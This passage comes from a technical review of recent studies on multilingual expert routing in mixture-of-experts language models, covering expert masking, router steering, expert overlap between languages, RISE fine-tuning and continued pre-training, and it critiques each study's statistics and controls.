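A control can also match the number of individual neurons removed, where neurons are the small units that make up each expert. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons by the size of their contribution on Chinese text, taking the routing weight into account. Removing the highest-ranked neurons reduced scores on Chinese exams to near chance, while removing the same number of low-ranked ones lowered them only slightly, so the number of neurons removed does not alone explain the loss.

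In the same study, neurons important for only one kind of text, such as Chinese, code or medicine, tended to cluster in certain experts, but those experts also served other kinds of text. Switching off a whole "Swahili expert" may therefore remove functions unrelated to Swahili.

### The 40% rule disfavours languages with close relatives

Whether an expert counts as exclusive depends on which other languages are in the comparison. Suppose 30% of the tokens in each of French, Spanish and German use an expert, and no tokens in the other seven languages do. Each of the three languages accounts for a third of the expert's use, summed across all ten languages, so the expert counts as shared.

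Now suppose another expert processes 20% of Bengali tokens and 2% of the tokens in each of the other nine languages. Bengali's share is

$$\frac{20}{20 + 9 \times 2} = 0.53$$

so this expert counts as Bengali-exclusive, provided it is among Bengali's 15 most used. Yet it serves all ten languages to some extent, while the first serves only three.

If we remove German from the first example, French and Spanish each account for half of the summed use, and the expert becomes exclusive to both without any change in the model. Adding a close relative of Bengali could have the opposite effect. With only two languages, one always has a share of at least 50%, and Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 70% when they used only English and Chinese to choose experts for their steering method.

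The bias probably affects the actual counts. The sample includes French, Spanish and German, and related languages tend to use similar experts. Zheng and colleagues report a Jaccard similarity of 0.74 between the sets of experts that Spanish and French use most. Bengali and Swahili have no close relatives in the sample, so the rule is more likely to count their experts as exclusive. This could partly explain the appendix's finding that low-resource languages have more exclusive experts.

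It could also partly explain why some languages withstand early masking better than others. A mask for French does not remove any expert that French uses about as much as Spanish and German do. A mask for Bengali is likely to remove more of the experts that Bengali relies on. Chen and colleagues attribute the resilience of high-resource languages to better access to shared experts, but weaker masks would produce a similar result.

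Zheng and colleagues' work shows how misleading it can be when a related or similar language is missing from the comparison. They chose 128 of Qwen3's 6,144 experts for Bengali, partly by dividing each expert's activation frequency in Bengali by its average frequency across all ten languages. This ratio is ten times the share Chen and colleagues use, so it has the same bias. Zheng and colleagues then trained these experts further on Bengali and, in a separate test, removed them. They scored answers to questions by F1, which measures their overlap with the correct answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

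| Language | After training | After removing the Bengali experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 54.2 | 1.0 |
| Telugu | 60.4 | 7.8 |
| Korean | 47.8 | 12.5 |
| Arabic | 49.2 | 26.8 |
| Russian | 27.2 | 17.9 |
| Swahili | 27.4 | 21.1 |
| Finnish | 23.4 | 19.4 |
| English | 24.0 | 24.6 |
| Indonesian | 27.6 | 31.0 |

Zheng and colleagues write that scores in languages other than Bengali fell only moderately, but Telugu and Korean lost most of theirs. The removed experts were clearly important for Bengali but not specific to it. The researchers also didn't compare the result with removing 128 random experts, so the test cannot show how much of the damage came from the choice of experts. The model still worked in English, so a general breakdown is unlikely.

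Chen and colleagues did not include Telugu among their ten languages, so they could have counted an expert as exclusive to Bengali even if the model used it just as much for Telugu.

The bias does not account for the effect of late masking. French has close relatives in the sample, so the rule should miss some of the experts French depends on. Masking the ones it did find still removed French from nearly all the answers.

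## Steering middle-layer routing towards the experts English uses

Unlike masking, which takes experts away from a language, steering raises certain experts' router scores so that the router selects them more often. It leaves the model's weights unchanged. Steering can help test whether English-like routing itself improves accuracy, since the amount of training data could also explain the correlation between the two. If a model does worse on Swahili maths problems because they don't reach the experts that handle maths in English, sending the problems to those experts should help. Bandarkar and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE and GPT-OSS-20B, and Chen and colleagues tried a different version on Qwen3.

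### Finding the experts for maths and medicine

Bandarkar and colleagues first looked for experts that a model uses more for maths than for general text, working only in English. Their maths text came from GSM8K, a collection of school-level problems, and their general text from FLORES. They calculated each expert's activation frequency in every text, averaged the frequencies over each collection and took the difference:

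$$\Delta_e = \frac{1}{N_{\text{maths}}}\sum_{i} \frac{a_i(e)}{L_i} \;-\; \frac{1}{N_{\text{general}}}\sum_{j} \frac{a_j(e)}{L_j}$$

Here $a_i(e)$ is the number of tokens in text *i* that go to expert *e*, and $L_i$ is the number of tokens in the text. If an expert receives 45% of maths tokens and 10% of general ones, the difference is 0.35. An expert counts as a maths expert if its difference exceeds a threshold τ, such as 0.3. Most experts had differences close to zero and a few had large positive ones, so the specialised experts were easy to identify.

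The researchers found medical experts in the same way, using a set of medical instructions and answers. The maths text matched its test more closely, because the test problems are translated from GSM8K, whereas the medical text shares only a subject with its test questions.

They used the divergence curves to choose which layers to steer. They chose layers 8 to 35 of 48 in Qwen3, 8 to 17 of 32 in Phi-3.5-MoE, and 4 to 19 of 24 in GPT-OSS.

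### Raising an expert's score

The soft version adds a fixed fraction of the standard deviation of all the router's scores for that token:

$$s_e' = s_e + \lambda \, \sigma(s)$$

Scaling by the standard deviation makes the same λ usable in models whose routers produce scores in very different ranges. The best value was usually 0.5. The hard version raises the expert's score to the highest score in the layer:

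$$s_e' = \max_j s_j + \varepsilon$$

The random number ε is tiny and only breaks ties. Both versions change the score before the softmax, so they affect an expert's weight as well as whether the router selects it.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0.8 and −1, each token uses two experts, and expert 3 is a maths expert. The standard deviation of the scores is 1.08, so soft steering with λ = 0.5 adds 0.54 to expert 3's score.

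| Steering | Score of expert 3 | Routing weights | Selected experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.18, 0.03 | 1 and 2 |
| Soft | 1.34 | 0.52, 0.19, 0.27, 0.03 | 1 and 3 |
| Hard | 2.00 | 0.41, 0.15, 0.41, 0.02 | 1 and 3 |

Soft steering changes the selection only when an expert is already close to being selected. If expert 4 were the maths expert, its score would rise from −1 to −0.46 and the router would still not select it. Hard steering selects the expert for every token, however low its original score.

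Hard steering can therefore activate an expert much more often than English text does. With a threshold of 0.3, an expert that handles only 35% of English maths tokens may have to process every token of a Swahili problem. Bandarkar and colleagues were surprised that this worked in GPT-OSS.

### Language experts and task experts

Steering towards maths experts would be risky if the same experts also specialised in particular languages. Bandarkar and colleagues checked for this overlap by comparing how often each expert activated on FLORES sentences in other languages and on their English versions. They called an expert multilingual if its activation frequency in any of those languages exceeded its English frequency by more than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, no expert in any of the four models, including OLMoE, was both multilingual and specialised for maths or medicine.

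In a single model, a lack of overlap between multilingual and maths experts is weak evidence that they are separate. GPT-OSS had 63 multilingual experts and nine maths experts out of 768. If the nine were selected at random, there would still be a 46% chance of no overlap. The lack of overlap across four models and two subjects is less likely to be due to chance. The threshold of 0.3 is also strict, so an expert whose share of tokens was 20 percentage points higher in both Bengali and maths would not count as a multilingual or a maths expert.

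Switching experts off had similar results. The researchers could suppress many multilingual experts in the middle layers, or task experts in the early and late layers, with little harm to performance. Performance fell sharply when they suppressed task experts in the middle layers or multilingual experts in the early and late layers. This fits the divergence curves, in which languages differ most near the input and output, and subjects differ most in the middle.

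*RA-MoE* also found that the most specialised experts in the middle layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite depended much more on the task than on the language. The model has 64 selectable experts per layer, and the paper identified the eight most specialised for maths in each middle layer, separately for English, Chinese and Spanish. The average Jaccard similarity between languages was 0.46, far above the 0.07 expected by chance. Between maths and general-knowledge questions in English, it was only 0.05.

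### Gains on maths and medical questions

Bandarkar and colleagues tested maths with the 250 MGSM problems in ten languages besides English. For medicine, they used 420 multiple-choice questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, in 14 languages besides English. The scores before and after steering are average percentages that exclude English.

| Test | Model | Experts boosted | Version | Before | After | Change in English |
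|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen3 | 22 | Soft | 76.4 | 78.0 | −0.4 |
| Maths | Phi-3.5-MoE | 12 | Soft | 57.5 | 58.9 | −2.4 |
| Maths | GPT-OSS | 9 | Hard | 68.9 | 71.5 | −0.4 |
| Medicine | Qwen3 | 23 | Hard | 68.2 | 69.1 | +0.7 |
| Medicine | Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | Soft | 57.8 | 58.8 | 0.0 |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS | 6 | Soft | 63.8 | 64.5 | −0.9 |

For maths, the researchers boosted only 22 of the 3,584 experts in the Qwen3 layers they steered.

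Across the three models, maths scores rose in 22 of the 30 combinations of model and language, stayed the same in three and fell in five. The largest losses were 4.4 points for Thai in Qwen3 and 2.8 for Chinese in GPT-OSS. But Thai gained 3.2 points in Phi-3.5-MoE, and Chinese gained 3.6 in both Qwen3 and Phi-3.5-MoE, so neither language seems unsuited to steering in general. Nearly 90% of the total improvement in GPT-OSS came from Swahili (9.6 points), German (7.6) and Russian (5.6).

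The medical scores rose in 32 of 42 combinations and fell in seven. Hindi lost the most, 2.1 points in Phi-3.5-MoE.

Even at face value, the gains are small compared with the gap between English and the other languages. Before steering, Qwen3 scored 95.2% on the English maths problems, almost 19 points above its average for the other languages. Steering closed about 8% of that gap. Across all three models and both tests, it closed roughly 4 to 13%.

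### How much of the gain could be noise?

With 250 problems, one problem is worth 0.4 points, and the standard error of a score near 76% is about 2.7 points. Most of the changes in single languages are smaller than that. But the same model attempts the same problems with and without steering, which allows a tighter comparison. If steering corrects *b* answers and spoils *c*, the standard error of the change is

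$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

where *n* is the number of problems. In Qwen3, Swahili gained 3.2 points, or eight problems. If steering corrected ten answers and spoiled two, chance alone would rarely produce so lopsided a result (p = 0.04). If it corrected 18 and spoiled ten, the gain would be well within the range of chance (p = 0.19). Bandarkar and colleagues don't report how many answers changed in each direction.

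They describe the improvements as statistically significant across languages. For maths, a simple t-test on the changes in the ten languages gives p-values of about 0.02 for Phi-3.5-MoE, 0.06 for GPT-OSS and 0.09 for Qwen3. Pooling the three models gives a p-value of about 0.001. These tests treat the languages as independent, but they aren't fully independent because every language uses translations of the same problems.

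A bigger concern is that the researchers tuned the threshold, strength and version of steering separately for each model, and they don't mention using a separate set of problems to do so. Suppose steering had no real effect and the average score varied by 0.8 points between settings, which is about the standard error for Qwen3. The best of five independent settings would still appear to improve the average by about 0.9 points. Real settings resemble one another, so the apparent improvement would be smaller, but it could account for part of a gain of one or two points.

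The choice of layers mattered more than any other setting. Bandarkar and colleagues found that steering even slightly outside the chosen layers lowered scores significantly. Boosting multilingual experts in the early and late layers at the same time tended to cancel the gains. They take this as confirmation that the middle layers have a distinct role. However, the divergence curves change gradually, so such an abrupt change in the effect of steering is odd, and they give no scores for the neighbouring layers. When a method works only within narrow limits, tuning is also more likely to explain some of its success.

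### A small boost for many experts

Chen and colleagues' method doesn't look for maths experts as such. They ran the MGSM problems through Qwen3 in English and Chinese and listed the 20 experts each language used most in every layer. They kept an expert if neither language accounted for more than 70% of its combined use in the two. In layers 10 to 39, counting from zero, they then raised the scores of these shared experts when the model worked in another language:

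$$s_e' = s_e + \lambda \, w_{\ell}(e) \, |s_e|$$

Here $w_{\ell}(e)$ is the share of the expert's use that comes from the source language ℓ, either English or Chinese. The absolute value makes negative scores rise too.

The best λ was about 0.022. With this value, an expert with a score of 2 and an English share of 0.6 gets a new score of 2 + 0.022 × 0.6 × 2 = 2.026. Since each language's share lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the boost is between about 0.7 and 1.5% of the score. This method gives a very small boost to as many as 40 experts per layer, whereas Bandarkar and colleagues gave a large one to a few experts.

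One weakness of the formula is that the boost depends on the absolute size of the scores. Adding 10 to every score in a layer would leave the softmax, and therefore the original routing, unchanged, but would make the boosts much larger. Scaling by the standard deviation avoids this problem.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on the easiest level of *PolyMath* (2025), a multilingual maths benchmark. The last two rows give the results of steering the early or late layers instead.

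| Steering | Bengali | Swahili | French | Spanish | Japanese | German | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 52.8 | 86.4 | 92.8 | 82.4 | 84.8 | 80.8 |
| From English | 86.4 | 60.0 | 88.0 | 94.4 | 82.4 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| From Chinese | 84.0 | 55.2 | 87.2 | 93.6 | 83.2 | 85.6 | 81.5 |
| Early layers | 85.6 | 49.6 | 86.4 | 92.8 | 79.2 | 84.0 | 79.6 |
| Late layers | 84.0 | 47.2 | 87.2 | 92.8 | 82.0 | 84.8 | 79.7 |

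This level of PolyMath has only 125 problems, so one problem is worth 0.8 points and the standard error of a single score is about 3.6 points at 80% accuracy. Steering from English produced a net gain of 14 correct answers out of 750, nine of them in Swahili, compared with a net gain of five when steering from Chinese.

Chen and colleagues conclude that steering works best between languages that are related or share a script, partly because Japanese improved when the source was Chinese but not when it was English. That improvement was only one more problem solved, and the two sources boost the same experts by slightly different amounts. For example, if English accounts for 60% of an expert's use, steering from English raises the expert's score by 1.3% and steering from Chinese raises it by 0.9%. German, which is closely related to English, gained nothing from English, but one more problem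 was solved with Chinese as the source.

The 125 problems also come directly from MGSM, so Chen and colleagues tested the method on translations of problems they had used to choose the experts. The overlap may matter little, since they chose the experts using only routing frequencies in English and Chinese. A more serious problem is that they report results for the best value of λ, which they apparently chose on the test problems. Values below 0.01 had no consistent effect, and performance fell sharply above 0.026. They don't say whether they also tuned λ when steering the early and late layers. If they didn't, the comparison favours the middle layers.

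Without steering, Bandarkar and colleagues measured 78.8% in French and 77.6% in Bengali on MGSM, while Chen and colleagues measured 86.4% and 84.8% on the same problems with the same Qwen3 model. Differences in prompting and scoring evidently affected the scores several times as much as steering did.

### Do other languages underuse the maths experts?

Steering changes only the routing, so a real improvement is causal evidence that routing affects accuracy, which the correlation between the two could not provide. Bandarkar and colleagues go further and argue that models perform worse in other languages partly because they fail to activate the experts they use for the same task in English.

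English scores fell slightly in all three models when the maths experts were boosted. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the gains in other languages, that boosting these experts makes a model better at maths in any language, however much that language already uses them. The medical results are less clear, with one rise, one fall and no change.

The English scores are inconclusive because English has less room for improvement, especially in Qwen3. A better test would check whether the languages that used the boosted experts least before steering gained the most, as they should if underuse is the problem. Gains were somewhat larger for low-resource languages in most of the tests, which is consistent with that explanation, but Bandarkar and colleagues don't report how often each language used the boosted experts.

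Boosting the same number of other experts would be another useful control. Bandarkar and colleagues write that random interventions generally made performance worse, but they give no figures. Boosting medical experts during maths problems would be even more informative, because those experts are also specialised and sit in the middle layers.

### Later tests on other models

The closest thing to an independent replication is in *RA-MoE*, which compares Bandarkar and colleagues' method with its own. The paper applies their method to OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite in six languages, with tests of maths, logic and general knowledge.

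| Model | No steering | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 26.9 | 27.1 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 42.3 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 46.1 | 46.4 |

The maths gains were a little larger, at 0.4 to 0.5 points, and 15 of the 18 maths scores rose. The gains are in the same direction as the original result but only about a fifth to a third as large. This may be partly because these models are older and weaker, and because researchers have less reason to tune a rival method carefully. Even so, a new model may not gain one or two points.

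Training a model to route more like English has worked better. *RA-MoE*'s method fine-tunes the model on tasks in the target language and adds a penalty when its routing differs from the English routing. The penalty applies only to problems that the model originally solved in English but not in the target language. This scored 2.4 points higher on average than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. In one test with Qwen1.5-MoE, Bengali maths accuracy was 29.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 30.2% when the penalty covered all layers and 32.9% when it covered only the middle ones. In Arabic and Spanish, the middle-layer penalty also scored highest, and the all-layer penalty matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning. These results are better evidence that the middle layers matter than the steering experiments are.

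Steering towards the experts that other languages use can also improve accuracy. On Japanese maths, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 53.1% with English as the target, to 51.7% with Chinese and to 51.2% with Spanish.

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers*, the original team (Bandarkar, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also trained four models on translated text in seven languages. They added a penalty for differences between a text's average middle-layer routing and that of its English version. Compared with the same training without the penalty, average scores rose in 13 of 14 model-language combinations and tied in the other, with a mean gain of 0.9 points. In Qwen3, maths scores rose in all four languages tested, but translation from English into those languages got worse.

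The penalty changed the routing but also made the hidden states more similar to those for English, so the improvement could come from either change. To separate the two, Bandarkar, Peng and colleagues trained only the routers. The results were inconsistent, and in 11 of 14 cases they were worse than those from ordinary training of the whole model. They conclude that the gains come mainly from changes in the representations that reach the routers.

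Compared with the original models, though, training only the routers raised the average score in 13 of 14 cases, by a mean of 1.0 point. This is close to the gain from steering and suggests that better routing can help a little even when the experts stay the same. But the routers were also trained on next-token prediction in the target language, so the gain may not come from the English-like routing. The researchers did not report training the routers the same way without the penalty, which would separate the two effects.

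## Overlap between the most used experts of different languages

Steering is meant to send other languages to experts that English already uses. In April 2026, Zheng and colleagues argued that low-resource languages seldom reach those experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B and Phi-3.5-MoE, they found that high-resource and low-resource languages rely on largely separate sets of experts, which they called "language routing isolation". In *SARA*, Dong, Liu and colleagues start from a similar observation and train the model to route low-resource languages more like high-resource ones. Zheng and colleagues take the opposite approach and train mainly the experts that a language already uses and other languages don't.

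### One list for the whole model

Zheng and colleagues count how often a language uses each expert and rank the experts from all layers together. They keep the top *K* for each language and calculate the Jaccard similarity of two languages' lists. Since both lists contain *K* experts, a similarity of *J* means that they share 2*KJ*/(1 + *J*) experts. The table converts the reference points that Zheng and colleagues give for Qwen3, with *K* = 128, into numbers of shared experts. They used the MGSM maths problems, except where the table compares two tests.

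| Comparison | Jaccard similarity | Shared experts out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| One language, two halves of its own text | 0.95 | 125 |
| Swahili, maths and reading questions | 0.77 | 111 |
| Spanish and French | 0.74 | 109 |
| Bengali, maths and reading questions | 0.67 | 103 |
| Two low-resource languages, average | 0.30 | 59 |
| English and Chinese | 0.24 | 50 |
| High-resource and low-resource language, average | 0.18 | 39 |
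| Two random lists | 0.01 | 3 |

A high-resource and a low-resource language share about 39 of their 128 most used experts, or almost a third. This overlap is modest, but too large to call "isolation." English and Chinese, the two languages with the most training data, share only 50, fewer than an average pair of low-resource languages, so the overlap can be small even between two high-resource languages.

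The overlap among low-resource languages is consistent with Chen and colleagues' masking experiment, in which switching off Bengali's early-layer experts also lowered accuracy in Swahili. The two languages are unrelated and use different scripts, so they may share experts that handle text in any language the model has learned poorly.

Subject matter also affects which experts a language uses most. About 25 of the 128 experts used most for Bengali drop out of that group when the text changes from maths problems to reading questions.

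### What the lists leave out

Qwen3 has 48 layers and uses eight experts in each, so every token involves 384 selections. An expert can process a given token only once, so the 128 experts on a language's list can account for at most a third of these selections, and would reach a third only if every token used all of them. At least two thirds of a language's routing is therefore outside its list, so two languages could have completely different lists and still send their tokens to the same experts most of the time.

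A shorter list makes the problem worse. If *K* were 30, the list would contain 0.5% of Qwen3's 6,144 experts and cover at most 8% of selections.

A list of the most used experts is also unlikely to draw evenly from all layers. Chen and colleagues found that routing entropy in Qwen3 stays fairly level through the early and middle layers, falls towards the output, and is lowest for low-resource languages, in line with the results of Bandarkar and colleagues. Where routing is concentrated, a few experts have very high activation frequencies, so they rank at the top of a list that combines all layers.

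Rasymas and Kvedaras found that, for Lithuanian, the top eight experts in the last layers of their four models received at least 55% of selections. In a model that uses eight experts per token, each of those eight therefore processes more than half of the tokens on average. Four such layers could fill a list of the 30 most used experts on their own. The similarity would then describe only the end of the model, where languages differ most.

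The chance level depends on the same thing. Two random lists of 128 experts share

$$\frac{128^2}{6144} \approx 2.7$$

experts on average, which gives the similarity of 0.01 in the table. But if both lists came entirely from the last eight layers, which contain 1,024 experts, chance alone would produce 16 shared experts and a similarity of about 0.07. The average of 0.18 between high-resource and low-resource languages is still well above that. A fairer baseline would draw as many random experts from each layer as the real lists contain.

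### Overlap with English, layer by layer

Comparing languages within each layer avoids most of these problems, because a busy late layer can't crowd out the others. Zheng and colleagues report these similarities with English for Qwen3 on MGSM:

| Language | Shallow layers | Middle layers | Deep layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Bengali | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Thai | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
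| Chinese | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Japanese | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| German | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Russian | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| French | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Spanish | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.25 |

Every language shares far fewer experts with English in the deep layers than in the middle ones. Only some languages also share fewer in the shallow layers. Compared with the middle layers, overlap there is almost 80% lower for Swahili and 45% lower for Bengali, but only slightly lower for Russian and no lower for Japanese. Chen and colleagues found that overlap varies less across layers for languages related to English, but that can't explain the result for Japanese, which is unrelated to English and written in a different script. The amount of training data is a more likely reason.

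Swahili provides the best evidence for isolation. If each layer's list contained eight experts, the number each token uses, two random lists would have a similarity of about 0.03. Swahili and English would then overlap barely more than chance at both ends of the model, though they clearly share some experts in the middle.

The early dip also depends on the test and the model. On TyDi QA, a set of reading questions, overlap with English in Qwen3 was 0.11 to 0.14 lower in the shallow layers than in the middle for Korean, Finnish, Arabic and Indonesian, but only 0.02 lower for Russian. The questions are not translations of one another, so differences in content may contribute to these results. In Phi-3.5-MoE, the average overlap on TyDi QA was 0.23 in the shallow layers, 0.22 in the middle and 0.05 in the deep layers, so there was no early dip. There was one on MGSM, where the averages were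 0.19, 0.32 and 0.12. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless write that the three-phase pattern holds consistently in both models.

Averaging over many layers could hide a dip in overlap near the input. Zheng and colleagues count Qwen3's first 18 layers as shallow when they select experts for training, whereas Chen and colleagues' early group contained only five layers. If the most used experts for Russian and English differed only in the first three or four layers, an average over 18 would barely show the difference.

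*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) covers many more models but leaves the same question open. It compares routing in 12 languages across 36 configurations, which differ in model size, number of experts and number of training languages. In 29 of them, routing diverged less in the middle third of the layers than in the average of the first and last thirds. High divergence in the last third alone could produce this result, so it doesn't show that routing also diverges more in the first third than in the middle. The paper also found no consistent link between stronger routing by language and the improvements in training loss from adding languages or experts, so separate experts for each language may not indicate or cause a better model.

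### How RISE chooses which experts to train

Zheng and colleagues used their routing analysis to design RISE, a method that improves a model in one language by training a small share of its experts and freezing everything else, including the router. Khandelwal and colleagues also adapted a model by training only part of it.

RISE ranks experts by two scores:

- *Specificity* is high when the target language uses an expert much more than languages do on average.
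- *Overlap* is high when many languages use an expert.

The method selects experts by specificity in the shallow and deep layers and by overlap in the middle.

| Layer group | Score | Qwen3 layers | Experts trained | Phi-3.5-MoE layers | Experts trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Specificity | 0–17 | 44 | 0–9 | 6 |
| Middle | Overlap | 18–29 | 32 | 10–21 | 4 |
| Deep | Specificity | 30–47 | 52 | 22–31 | 6 |

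This comes to 128 of Qwen3's 6,144 experts, or 2.1%, and 16 of Phi-3.5-MoE's 512, or 3.1%.

The method is meant to improve Bengali without harming other languages. An expert learns only from the tokens that it processes, and a change to an expert affects only the tokens that go through it. If no Swahili token ever reaches the trained experts, the model's output in Swahili stays exactly the same. Zheng and colleagues prove this, and they also derive a limit for the more realistic case in which another language *r* sometimes uses the trained experts *S*:

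$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta f \rVert \;\le\; C \sum_{e \in S} p_r(e)\, L_e\, \lVert \Delta\theta_e \rVert$$

The left side is the average change in the model's output for that language. On the right, $p_r(e)$ is the expert's activation frequency in the language, $\Delta\theta_e$ is the change to the expert's weights, $L_e$ measures how sensitive the expert's output is to changes, and *C* measures how sensitive the rest of the model is. The limit holds only if the training does not alter the other language's routing. Freezing the router does not guarantee this, because changed hidden states can still lead it to select different experts later on.

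RISE does not meet the condition for the exact result, since it chooses a quarter of its experts because many languages use them. The results also suggest that separate experts do not explain why training leaves the other languages unharmed. Without the 128 Bengali experts, the model lost most of its Telugu score, so Telugu relies heavily on them too. Yet training them on Bengali had raised that score from 58.6 to 60.4. The updates were apparently small enough, or useful enough for both languages, not to harm Telugu.

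### Results against simpler choices

Training with RISE on TyDi QA raised the Bengali F1 score from 51.5 to 54.2 in Qwen3 and from 36.0 to 46.9 in Phi-3.5-MoE. RISE was the best method that Zheng and colleagues tried on Qwen3, but on Phi-3.5-MoE, training the experts that Bengali uses most gave a higher score of 49.5. Zheng and colleagues suggest that with only 16 experts per layer, the most used experts and the most specific ones are largely the same. That overlap could explain similar scores, but not why the simpler method did better.

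The F1 scores may reflect the form of the answers more than the model's understanding. Qwen3 scores 24 in English, less than half its Bengali score, although English is its best language in most tests. F1 penalises extra words, so a correct answer in a full sentence can score poorly. Training on the same kind of question can teach a model to answer briefly.

MGSM is a better test because the models were not trained on it. The table shows Qwen3's accuracy after training on TyDi QA. ESFT is an earlier method that trains only the experts most relevant to a task, and LoRA adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model.

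| Method | Bengali | Average of nine other languages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.0 | 84.0 |
| 128 random experts | 49.0 | 83.2 |
| ESFT | 48.0 | 83.7 |
| RISE for Bengali | 55.0 | 83.5 |
| LoRA | 65.0 | 82.5 |

Choosing experts with RISE gave a Bengali score six points higher than choosing them at random. Using RISE for Russian gave the same Bengali score as the random experts, 49.0, which suggests that choosing experts for the right language matters. But LoRA gained more than twice as much as RISE, and its average across all ten languages was the highest in the table, at 80.8 compared with 80.7. LoRA's main drawback was in Swahili, where accuracy fell from 48.0% to 41.0%. In Phi-3.5-MoE, LoRA also reduced Thai accuracy from 26.5% to 10.0%.

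Some of the improvement in Bengali may come from shorter answers. Zheng and colleagues' score for the original Qwen3 is more than 30 points below those that Chen and colleagues and Bandarkar and colleagues measured on the same test. Cut-off answers may be one reason. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, the original model sets up a problem about running speed correctly, but its output stops before the result, so the scoring program takes the last number it finds, which is the distance. In another example, the model makes a real mistake, treating a rise of 150% as multiplication by 1.5. If many answers were cut off, any training that made them more concise would raise the score.

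Zheng and colleagues also note that their main results come from single runs without significance tests. The accuracies are all multiples of half a percentage point, which implies 200 problems per language, so the lead over random experts is 12 problems.

*RA-MoE* includes an independent test of RISE on three other models, with maths, logic and general-knowledge questions in six languages. These are the average scores:

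| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | RISE | RA-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 29.0 | 29.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 52.1 | 52.8 | 54.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 48.7 | 49.5 | 51.4 |

RISE outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on the same data by 0.6 to 0.8 points. Making the middle layers route more like English added another 1.4 to 1.9 points. In these tests, encouraging languages to share experts was more effective than training language-specific experts, though the developers of the expert-sharing method made the comparison.

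### Leaving out one group of layers

Zheng and colleagues also trained versions of RISE without the selected experts from one group of layers. The Bengali score fell most without the shallow or deep group and least without the middle group. No single group matched the full method. Zheng and colleagues interpret the small loss without the middle group as further evidence that the middle layers are language-agnostic and need less adaptation.

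The layer groups are unequal, as in Chen and colleagues' masking experiment. The middle group covers 12 layers, while the other two cover 18 each. Leaving out the middle group removes 32 trained experts, compared with 44 for the shallow group and 52 for the deep one, unless the other groups received the unused budget. RISE spreads its budget almost evenly across layers, training about 2.4 experts per layer in the shallow group, 2.7 in the middle and 2.9 in the deep group. The smaller loss from leaving out the middle group may therefore partly reflect its smaller number of layers. RISE also uses a different selection rule in the middle layers, so the ablation cannot show what would happen if it trained Bengali's most specific experts there instead of the shared ones.

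## How continued pre-training in other languages changes routing

RISE trains a few chosen experts and freezes the router. Continued pre-training resumes next-token training of a finished base model on new text and usually updates every parameter, so it can show how routing changes when a model is trained on much more text in a language. In May 2026, one team reported doing this with OLMoE in seven languages, and another studied Hebrew and Japanese in Qwen3 and Nemotron-3-Nano. Both found the strongest separation between languages in the last layers, but their results for the first layers differ.

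### Seven languages in equal shares

Khandelwal and colleagues started from the base version of OLMoE, which had processed about 5 trillion tokens of mostly English text. They trained it on another 35 billion tokens of web text, sampling documents evenly from English, Arabic, Czech, Spanish, Finnish, Hindi and Russian. They expected routing to become more language-specific as English lost its dominance.

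Load balancing allowed the languages to use separate experts. With equal shares of the tokens, each of the seven languages could fill about nine of the 64 experts in a layer. But with full separation, the router could hardly treat one Finnish word differently from another. Each token goes to eight experts, and there are only nine ways to choose eight experts from nine, compared with 4.4 billion ways to choose them from the whole layer.

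The table shows how the extra training changed the model. MultiBLiMP tests grammar by checking whether a model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Language | Perplexity | MultiBLiMP | Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.5 → 13.4 | 98.1 → 97.7 | 59.0 → 39.0 |
| Arabic | 5.7 → 3.0 | 82.8 → 96.0 | 30.7 → 34.4 |
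| Czech | 11.3 → 4.5 | 75.8 → 94.0 | 35.4 → 35.4 |
| Spanish | 10.2 → 6.8 | 92.8 → 97.1 | 30.9 → 36.4 |
| Finnish | 17.8 → 5.0 | 75.3 → 96.3 | 31.6 → 32.8 |
| Hindi | 3.2 → 2.0 | 93.0 → 99.1 | 29.6 → 32.8 |
| Russian | 7.0 → 4.2 | 87.0 → 96.0 | 35.4 → 36.8 |

The model became much better at predicting text and recognising correct grammar in the six new languages, but its reading comprehension stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. In English, its perplexity and grammar worsened only slightly, but its reading comprehension score fell by 20 points. Khandelwal and colleagues nevertheless describe the English loss as slight. The routing results therefore come from a model that has learned the form of the new languages better than it can answer questions in them.

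### Routing spreads out, and the last layers separate

Before the extra training, languages other than English shared a small group of experts in the final layer, while English used very different ones. Muennighoff and colleagues had noticed a similar grouping in OLMoE, where one expert received many Cyrillic and Devanagari letters.

During the extra training, the model began routing the other languages to more experts. Their routing entropy rose towards that of English without reaching it. In the final layers, their routing also diverged. Hindi and Catalan, for example, came to use clearly different experts, while Czech and Slovak used similar ones. Divergence between languages hardly changed in the middle layers and fell slightly in the first layer, where it was lowest. Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that their hypothesis held only in the final layers.

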